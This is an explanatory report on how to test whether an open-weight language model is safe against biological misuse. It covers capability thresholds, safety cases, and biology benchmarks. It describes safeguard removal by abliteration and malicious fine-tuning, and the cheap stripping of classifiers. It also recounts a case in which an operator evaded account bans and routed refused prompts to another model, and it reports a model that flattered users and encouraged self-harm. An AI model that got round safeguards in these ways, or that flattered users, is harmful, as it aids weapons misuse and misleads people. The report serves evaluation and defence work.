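# Testing whether an open-weight language model is safe against biological misuse

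## Open-weight models and the biological misuse question

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Large language models, which produce text in reply to text, matter most for biological risk, and the strongest open-weight ones now trail the leading commercial systems by months rather than years. Biological misuse means using such a model to help make or spread a disease agent or toxin to cause harm. The concern extends beyond open models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer watch how people use the model and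 tighten the controls later, as a company can when it keeps the model on its own computers. The model's safety then depends on what other people can turn it into, and a test of the released version captures that only in part.

### Weights, training and refusal

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively small program that computes with them. A large model has many billions of weights, which begin as random values. During training, the developer shows the model fragments of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights after each error to make the right continuation a little more probable. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of science, but not as readable text, so nobody can find a passage on virology in the file.

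Engineers call this long first phase pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on selected data or tasks. It adjusts the weights in the same way but uses far less material. Developers use it to turn a bare text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and to train the assistant to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove knowledge afterwards. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the answer.

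Most open-weight models are not fully open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it. The equivalent for a language model would include the training data and training code, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most frontier releases include neither. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models. The missing data and code make little difference to a hostile user, who can run and alter the model with the weights alone. They matter more to outside testers, who cannot check what hazardous material went into a model without the training data.

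### What a developer gives up by publishing

The safeguards around a commercial model are largely separate from its weights. Providers run classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish a classifier alongside an open model, but whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out, a step that Casper and colleagues call trivial.

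The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights, and users can change the weights too. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activity that removes safeguards or adds harmful ability. One method is fine-tuning. Another is abliteration, which makes a model stop refusing requests of any kind. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions more than 8,000 models listed under "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models. That count includes both weak and strong models, but Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organization RAND, reports that her team tested several highly capable open-weight models and found the removal of their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues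 cite research in which fine-tuning on common, benign datasets eroded a model's safety training. Many people can use a single altered copy because it can be shared as easily as the original.

This limits what anyone can learn from testing a model as released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered at a much higher rate than the US models tested, but at a lower rate than other Chinese models. The testers left its refusal training in place and tried to get around it only by prompting, and they describe their results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. They also scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer counted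 as much as a correct one. To get closer to the worst case, an evaluator has to tamper with the model, for instance by malicious fine-tuning, which means training it toward harm as an adversary would.

A developer also has no record of how people use a downloaded model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading its weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, without sending a query to Z.ai. A hostile user with similar hardware could do the same, and Z.ai would have no conversations to inspect or account to close.

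The developer also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can stop offering a model, which makes it harder to find, but copies already downloaded still work.

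One practical obstacle does survive release. The largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of frontier open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. It is doubtful how long this will hold for any given level of ability. Among the findings collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is one from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. (Open weights also bring real benefits, such as private hosting of sensitive data and research on model internals, and more than 70 companies urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit them.)

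### The Claude cases of 2026

The provider of a closed model keeps powers over its use that it would lose by publishing the weights. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, gives an unusually detailed account of how such powers are used. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. To its knowledge, no other company had published evidence of this kind.

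In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, which means altering the virus to give it new or stronger properties. It suggested that civilians would do the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company offers no service. The platform routed their traffic through the United States to hide its origin. The investigators banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI laboratories and government authorities, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developers had also built a fallback, so that prompts Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead.

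In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher could use only the weakest class of Claude models. Anthropic judged the uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it, to be limited and mostly clerical. The classifiers hardly interfered in the remaining three cases because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known biological weapons with catastrophic potential. In one, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on a family of poxviruses in about an hour. The other two concerned toxins with plausible medical uses.

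None of these cases is a discovery of a weapons program, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and most of the agents, so outsiders cannot check its judgments. It also sells access to closed models and has an interest in showing that oversight works. Its admission that a banned operator returned within days deserves more credence than the rest because it runs against that interest.

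The cases do show that detection depended heavily on Anthropic running the model itself. Its staff could read the blocked requests, compare account and network records, link many identities to one operator, and cut off access, if only briefly. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, for violations of all kinds. If the same scientists had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their institute's own machines, its developer would have had nothing to investigate. After refusals, the prompts went to other models. Anthropic does not name these models or say whether they were open, but a safeguard on one model protects little if users can easily switch to a comparable model without it.

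### From information to an attack

Even a model that answered every question would not give its user a biological weapon. In her interview with RAND, Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain the materials, design, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon, and release it. Some of the barriers are technical, and others are operational or a matter of motive. Written instructions do not supply a restricted sample, the equipment to work with it, or practical skill. Much of what makes an experiment succeed is tacit knowledge, which experienced scientists have but seldom write down.

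A high score on a biology exam therefore does not measure the probability of an attack, though information may still be harmful. How much it matters depends on what else a person has. Someone with no laboratory gains little from a correct protocol, whereas someone who already has materials, equipment and colleagues may lack only the answer to a particular technical problem. The scientists in the Claude cases seem mostly to have been in the latter position. Language models can also help at later stages than a textbook can, because a user can describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Guerra concedes that researchers find it very hard to test the risk from end to end and rely on snapshots of where a model might help.

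Her team's strategy for preventing a pandemic-scale attack therefore has four layers: control over access to information, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, early detection of misuse, and a response quick enough, with attribution good enough, to deter attackers. Model safeguards belong to the first layer. In her view, they might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state program. Publishing a model's weights weakens the first layer but does not affect DNA screening, so the danger an open model adds depends partly on defenses outside the model.

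### How far open models trail closed ones

How much an open release could add also depends on how capable open models are. Estimates from 2026 put their general ability about four to eight months behind that of the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one capability index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 index points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, using its own tests, put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. It later judged GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, to be on a par with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

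Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results are also imperfect, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

One widely circulated estimate of the gap covers only hacking tasks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI states that the result does not support inferences about other capabilities, so it is not evidence about biology. Even in cyber, the gap has not clearly kept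 shrinking. Epoch AI measured it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

Direct comparisons in biology are scarcer and older. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites one from OpenAI, made before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably, and the best models on the test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. This small spread may mean that open models had nearly caught up in biology, or that the test had become too easy to distinguish strong models. In the more recent RAND interview, Guerra describes open models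 as "quite comparable" to frontier ones, which favors the first explanation, though she gives no figures there.

Open-weight models may also acquire dangerous abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of open-weight models, including Z.ai, of doing this covertly and on a large scale. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could gain hazardous biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology, and it did not inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, but if the experimental result holds, a developer cannot assume its model is harmless because its distillation data contained no biology.

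Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. It responded with stronger restrictions on biological queries. If open models catch up with closed ones in biology at anything like the pace they do in general, which nobody has yet shown, their developers will face the same uncertainty within a year, and such restrictions will not constrain anyone who downloads the weights.

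## Stating the safety claim to be tested

No test can refute the bare statement that an open-weight model is safe against biological misuse. If a virologist got useful help from the model, the developer could answer that the statement was about novices. If a team spent a million dollars removing the safeguards, the developer could answer that no terrorist has that kind of money. To be testable, the statement has to fix five things in advance:

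- who the adversary is;
- the adversary budget, meaning the money, computing power, data and skill that the evaluation assumes this adversary has;
- the harm in question;
- the comparison, meaning what the adversary could do without the model;
- how long the statement should hold.

A developer might claim that its model will not enable a person with an undergraduate science degree to produce a known agent capable of killing thousands, unless that person could have done so with the tools of 2021. The claim would cover the two years after release and any version of the model that a skilled engineer could make for $5 million. It is clumsy, but evidence could count against it, and two testers would understand it the same way.

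### The adversary and the budget

Developers seldom describe the adversary this closely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon mentions only "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind only "low to medium resourced actors". Microsoft mentions people with a science education and experts at doctoral level. Meta's descriptions range from small cells of modest skill to well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe any attackers. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major publishers of open weights, have published little description of this kind, although they have the least control over their models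 after release.

The project proposes describing an adversary by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table gives the two ends of each scale and the project's biological example, a radicalized microbiologist who works alone.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The radicalized microbiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Redefines what the field thinks possible | Runs a model independently (tier 2 of 5) |
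| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach (tier 3 of 5) |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution with 100 or more members | Alone (tier 1 of 5) |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Shared university laboratory (tier 2 of 4) |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Under $1,000 (tier 1 of 5) |
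| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | One to six months (tier 4 of 5) |

A label such as "moderately capable" would leave out most of this. The microbiologist does not need a model to explain textbook biology, so a knowledge quiz would reveal little about the danger from this person. Help with planning and logistics matters more, and people who stand in for the attacker in a study should have laboratory expertise. The example also puts the microbiologist in the tier of people who run their own models, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer interfaces, which fits the tier below. This inconsistency matters for open weights because someone in the lower tier would probably need another person to set up a downloaded model.

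The financial tiers are based on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its program to make the nerve agent sarin. The project calls its top tier preliminary because there are so few expensive cases.

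A safety claim has to describe both the person who tampers with the model and the person who uses it to attack, and it should usually assume that the first is much richer and more skilled than the second. The budget for tampering should therefore not be based on what terrorists can afford. Altered copies circulate freely, so a novice can use an expert's work. The expert need not intend harm, since a company might train a model for legitimate biology, make it more dangerous in the process, and publish the result.

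Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made roughly this assumption when they tested gpt-oss for OpenAI before its release. Their adversary has expertise in machine learning, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, at least twenty times the cost of nearly all the European plots. The adversary cannot build a comparable model from scratch. Yet they judged the model against a danger level that concerns help to novices. They note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their training data, and give this as a reason to read their results as an upper bound on the help a novice would get.

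Budgets also have to include the cost of running a model. In hacking research that the Tsinghua project cites, AISI found that models succeeded more often when testers let them generate more text per task, and that earlier evaluations had allowed too little. Biology tasks may not behave the same way, but a claim that includes only the cost of training would not cover an attacker who spends more on running the model.

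### The harm, the comparison and the period

Some developers have already set out the harms they are worried about as capability thresholds, which describe in advance what a model would have to make possible before its developer must respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for biological and chemical weapons, called High and Critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 also has two.

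| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Stated comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works through laboratory equipment by itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle of a regulated or new one | None |
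| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate science degrees | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |

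OpenAI's High threshold specifies the user, the harm and the comparison, which are three of the five things a claim must specify. It requires "meaningful" assistance but doesn't quantify it, and it sets no tampering budget or time period. OpenAI does say elsewhere in the framework that its evaluations should include fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights.

The two companies' lower thresholds are similar but could produce different verdicts on the same model. A model that enabled a novice to create a known agent would meet OpenAI's threshold even if the novice could not spread it. Anthropic's threshold also requires deployment and the potential for catastrophe. OpenAI separately defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model below both companies' thresholds might therefore still help someone kill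 a dozen people with a toxin. Developers rarely make this clear when they announce that a model is "safe".

What the model is compared with can change the answer just as much. A model might help a novice greatly compared with working from textbooks, somewhat compared with searching the web, and not at all compared with the best open model already available. All three findings could be correct, and a developer who reports only the last has chosen the one that makes the model look safest. OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoid this problem by comparing against the tools available in a fixed year. That comparison becomes more artificial with time, since nobody in 2026 is limited to the tools of 2021.

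OpenAI regards any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because tools and methods keep improving after the test. It plans to watch for new techniques and reassess when necessary. If a reassessment shows that the safety claim no longer holds, the developer of a closed model can tighten controls, but the developer of an open model can only announce this. Before releasing an open model, the developer therefore has to allow for improvements over the period the claim covers, by requiring the model to fall well below the threshold.

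The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to bring it closer to the threat the company had in mind. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra had come near the Critical level for cybersecurity. "Below High" therefore means little unless the policy version is given. Developers also have no common standard. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

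### Three claims a developer might make

With those five things fixed, a developer can argue for an open release in three main ways.

The inability claim is that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after tampering. To support it, evaluators must show that they tampered at least as skillfully as the adversary would, and that the strongest version they produced stayed below the threshold. They must also show that their tests cover steps an attacker cannot avoid, so that a model that fails the tests would also be unable to help the attacker succeed, and that the model is far enough below the threshold to stay there for the stated period. One altered version is enough to refute the claim if it can be made within the budget and carries the specified user over the threshold. A cheap new technique that sharply raises the model's scores would show that the evaluators had not found the worst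 case, though it would not by itself refute the claim.

Evidence that a model is incapable of something is always weaker than evidence that it is capable. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. His claim is too strong for a model that fails elementary tasks by a wide margin after a determined attempt to improve it, but it is closer to the truth for recent models. In the same month, Anthropic could not rule out, even after extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at its 2025 pace. Inability is the best safety claim a developer can make, but developers will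 probably be able to make it for fewer and fewer leading models.

A developer that cannot make that claim may fall back on the cost claim, which holds that restoring the ability would cost more than the adversary can pay. This claim depends on safeguards in the weights or on data filtering, which removes hazardous material before training. Testers must try several kinds of attack, include the cost of expert labor and data as well as computing, and show that the cheapest successful attack exceeds the adversary's budget, since a single success within that budget refutes the claim. They must also rule out workarounds, such as getting the missing knowledge from a second model.

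If one group pays $2 million for the restoration and shares the result, everyone else can download it. The safety claim should therefore assume the budget of the best-funded party that might publish a restored copy, whatever its motive. A budget typical of terrorists is far too low. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra describes tamper-resistant safeguards as the ideal but doubts that researchers will ever achieve them. She adds that closed models are not tamper-free either. Even so, a high restoration cost could delay misuse and reduce the number of people able to begin it, which is useful as long as the developer does not present it as prevention.

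The marginal claim is that releasing the model, even if the model is dangerous, adds little to what people can already get. To support it, the developer has to identify the existing alternatives, show that the adversary can obtain them, and put as much effort into tampering with them as with the new model. It then has to show that the new model has at most a small advantage over them in the respects that matter for an attack. Test scores alone do not settle this. Wallace and colleagues note that their own comparison left out ease of fine-tuning, ease of running the model and the rate of false answers. A fair comparison that finds a larger gap refutes the claim, as does evidence that the adversary cannot obtain the supposed alternative.

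Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with, among other models, a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. They used this version as an upper limit on what someone might extract from o3 by tricking it. This is a reasonable way to compare abilities, but it overstates what an adversary already has, because a real user of o3 faces refusals and may lose the account. It would therefore make an open release look less important than it is. They also compared gpt-oss with rival open models but did not fine-tune those models, so they probably understated what was already available.

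### The safety case

A test score supports none of these claims until someone explains why it should. A safety case supplies the explanation. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and regulators of hazardous industries such as nuclear power have long asked operators for one. For the inability claim, a bare version would look like this:

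1. The evaluators' altered model is at least as capable as any that an adversary could make within the budget.
2. That model scores below a level set in advance on tests of the relevant biology.
3. A model that scores below that level cannot give the specified user enough help to cause the specified harm.
4. No likely improvement in methods or tools during the stated period would change steps 1 to 3.
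5. Therefore the model is safe against this adversary, for this harm and over this period.

Each step needs different evidence. A record of the tampering attempts supports the first, and test results support the second. The third needs studies that connect test scores with what people achieve in practice, and the fourth is a forecast. Published evaluations tend to give the most evidence for the second step, which is usually the least doubtful. Writing out the argument makes this mismatch visible and shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If a reader is 90 percent confident in each of the four steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 66 percent.

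Both companies have moved toward this form. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic stopped basing its industry recommendations on fixed safety levels and instead asked for "a strong argument" that the relevant people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong and would prefer that third parties judge. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or deployment. It mentions safety cases together with evidence that models behave as intended, but does not present one for releasing weights.

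An open-weight release would need a different safety argument from the ones OpenAI and Anthropic usually make. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists three ways to argue that malicious users will not cause severe harm: they cannot get the necessary help from the model, monitoring will catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. A developer cannot monitor use or control access once the weights are public. Anthropic's recommended argument covers harm through stolen weights, and for its novel-weapons threshold it expects security that could withstand well-resourced thieves. That security offers no protection if anyone can download the weights. The safety case for an open-weight model can therefore rest only on what the model can do after others alter it, what resources the alteration requires, or what is already available elsewhere.

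### Absolute and marginal risk

The inability and cost claims are about absolute risk, which is the risk from a model's abilities, whatever else is available. The marginal claim is about the risk that a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. The marginal view is right that if an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding another protects almost nobody and deprives researchers of a useful tool. Anthropic makes a related argument about its own policy. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but it now argues that a developer that stops alone may let the least careful companies set the pace of development.

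This reasoning causes trouble when several developers use it one after another. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a biology test, and experts have agreed that a model scoring 60 or above gives novices dangerous help. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring 3 points more than the best open model at the time, so the scores are 53, 56, 59, 62 and 65. Every developer can truthfully report that its model adds only 3 points, because the baseline includes the earlier releases. Yet the fourth model passes the danger threshold, and the fifth scores 15 points more than the original best model.

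Measurement error makes the drift harder to see. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests have margins of error several percentage points wide. On such a test, a gain of 3 points may be indistinguishable from no gain, so all five developers could report that they had found no significant increase. Anyone who compared the fifth model with the original one would probably see the difference, but a purely marginal assessment never asks for that comparison. (Points on a test are not units of risk, and real steps would be uneven. The same thing happens with any series of small increases.)

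Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the company's gpt-oss added little biological risk to that of existing open models. They cautioned that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical levels without any clear jump.

The simplest protection is a fixed baseline. If the fifth model in the example is compared with the tools of 2021, the four models before it are not part of the baseline. The developers would also have to use the same baseline and assume the same adversary, because otherwise, as the Tsinghua project argues, each measures from a different starting point. OpenAI's framework still allows a marginal argument. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk,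 it announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is hard to meet with an open release, because users can remove the safeguards.

Anthropic's rules address the temptation to report only the small number more directly. The company commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. If marginal reasoning plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report. Otherwise, approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy is enough. These rules are voluntary and cover closed models, but a publisher of open weights could disclose risk in the same way. In the example, the fifth developer would then have to report both that its model adds 3 points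 to the open frontier and that it is 5 points above the level at which novices get dangerous help.

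## Choosing and scoring biology tests

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model can help someone build a working weapon, so they use proxy tests, which are harmless tasks whose results stand in for a dangerous ability. Most proxy tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers a small part of what an attack requires, and its score depends partly on how the testers wrote the questions, marked the answers and chose the experts for comparison.

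### Multiple-choice questions

The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice. The best-known one on this subject is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a public set of four-option questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and a model that guessed would get about 25 percent. Testers can mark thousands of answers without employing a biologist.

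WMDP measures whether a model recognizes facts relevant to weapons. It does not test whether the model can plan with those facts, and it leaves out all the physical work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, RAND's Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) judge that textbook-style benchmarks generally have low external validity, meaning that their scores are a poor guide to risk outside the test. Multiple-choice options also help the model. When the RAND team asked one set of questions both with and without options, all seven models did slightly better with them, even though the list had 53 entries.

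SecureBio, a nonprofit that develops many of the field's tests, makes guessing harder by requiring the model to select every correct option. If a question has five statements, any of which may be true, there are 32 possible answers and a guesser has about a 3 percent chance of being right. SecureBio uses this format in tests of general molecular biology and of the knowledge needed to work with particular pathogens, but these tests are still quizzes. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe how SecureBio has tried to move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands what someone could do with biology.

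### Laboratory troubleshooting

Experiments often fail for reasons that textbooks don't mention, so a model that can diagnose a failure may be more useful to an attacker than one that can recite facts. The most prominent test of this skill is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. It has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, some with laboratory images, and the model must select all the correct statements. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts on questions in their specialties.

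Scores have risen since. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* put the latest models at 55 to 61 percent in 2026, about level with teams of leading virologists. SecureBio reports that one pre-release model surpassed every other model SecureBio had tested. The organization's public dashboard, which it says covers more than three years and nine companies, shows frontier models scoring above the expert baselines and still improving.

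The experts' score of 22 percent does not measure how often virologists solve problems in their own laboratories. The questions are hard by design, and a partly correct selection counts as wrong. At work, the same people can look at the sample again, ask a colleague or repeat the experiment. The test also starts with a clear description of the problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory might not notice the detail that matters and would still need the skill to carry out the correction. The test does not cover obtaining materials, producing an agent in quantity or releasing it.

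ProtocolQA tests a related skill, finding the mistake in a written laboratory protocol. Its questions come from LAB-Bench, a public collection of biology tests. In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues removed the answer options, asked for short written answers and had another language model, GPT-4o, mark them. They also used a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, built by OpenAI with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some of its answers are so obscure that a person might have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field to find them.

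A model may have seen public protocols in training, so Wallace and colleagues introduced a new test, TroubleshootingBench. They asked biologists with PhDs to write out procedures that they had personally used in the laboratory and that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, the biologist had to change several steps. The biologist then wrote three questions about each procedure. Each question introduced an error into a step and described how the experiment then turned out. The questions focus on physical details that written methods often leave out, such as how to prepare a tissue sample.

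The biologists submitted more than 100 protocols. After they had checked one another's work, the team kept 52, which made 156 questions. Twelve independent experts, each with a PhD in a relevant field and at least a year of laboratory experience, then answered one question from each protocol, and the models answered the same 52. The team set the comparison level at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, so a model had to match a strong expert rather than an average one.

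This design makes memorization unlikely and compares people and models on identical questions. But with 52 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the test can separate a weak model from an expert but not two similar models. Each question also contains a known, planted error, whereas a real experiment may fail for several reasons at once or for one that nobody ever identifies.

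### Long written answers

An attacker also has to plan, and a short answer about one faulty step reveals little about a model's ability to plan. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific therefore wrote questions that need long answers and cover every stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea through acquiring materials to release. A language model marks each answer against a detailed rubric of what a good answer should contain. According to OpenAI, experts score about 20 percent. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test also uses rubrics and has 70 questions on subjects that only a few specialists know well.

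These questions come closer than the others to a request that an attacker might make, and they are among the few that deal with acquisition and release. But a rubric awards points for what an answer contains, whereas a single wrong step can ruin an experiment. A ten-step plan with one such error might score 90 percent, and a novice probably could not tell which step was wrong.

### Agents and biological software

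An agent is a language model connected to other software, so it can search the web, run programs and correct its mistakes over many steps. This matters for biology because an agent might supply the expertise usually needed to operate the specialized programs that now predict how proteins behave and design new ones.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models, four closed and three open-weight, on the early part of this work. They first asked which program would suit a given task. When the question described the task in general terms and listed the options, six of the seven scored above 80 percent, and the open models did about as well as the closed ones. All seven did worse on questions about specific design problems with some potential for harm.

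The agents then had to run two programs themselves. One predicts which changes to a viral protein would help a virus escape antibodies. The testers removed the results tables from the published paper and its code, and gave each agent ten attempts at every version of the task. An attempt succeeded only if the final number was within 0.01 of the correct value. Agents that accepted the task could generally do it, but not on every attempt, and failures often came from a single mistake that an attentive human partner might have caught. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help. For the other program, which designs proteins, the testers checked whether the agent followed a workable procedure, but not whether the resulting protein would function.

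The study is good evidence that agents can get such software running, but weak evidence that they can design anything useful with it. Lee and colleagues note that current design programs often require people to filter many candidates and test them in a laboratory, and their tasks included neither step. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that on its agent benchmark, ABC-Bench, models exceed human experts on well-documented work that is mostly code, and are closer to the experts' level on work that requires biological creativity.

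### Refusals and toxin designs

Computational output raises a problem for scoring. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and scientists write it as a string of letters. If a model answers a request for a toxin with such a string, an ordinary reader cannot tell a plausible protein from gibberish. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, built SPIKE-Bench to make this distinction. Its 631 prompts each describe what a known toxin does and ask the model for a sequence. An answer counts as a predicted risk only if it gets through three stages:

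1. The model complies with the request.
2. The answer contains a sequence that, according to two programs, resembles natural proteins and would fold about as well as known toxins do.
3. Another program predicts that the sequence is toxic.

Quan and colleagues tested 32 models and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how often a model refused and how often its answers passed all three stages.

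| Model | Weights | Prompts refused | Prompts that led to a predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 100% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 42.3% | 24.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 0.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-5.2 refused two-fifths of the prompts and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet they produced predicted risks at nearly the same rate. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, also refused nothing but could hardly write a plausible protein. A test that scored only refusals would put it in the same category as DeepSeek-V3, and would not detect the change if a successor that also refused nothing became capable.

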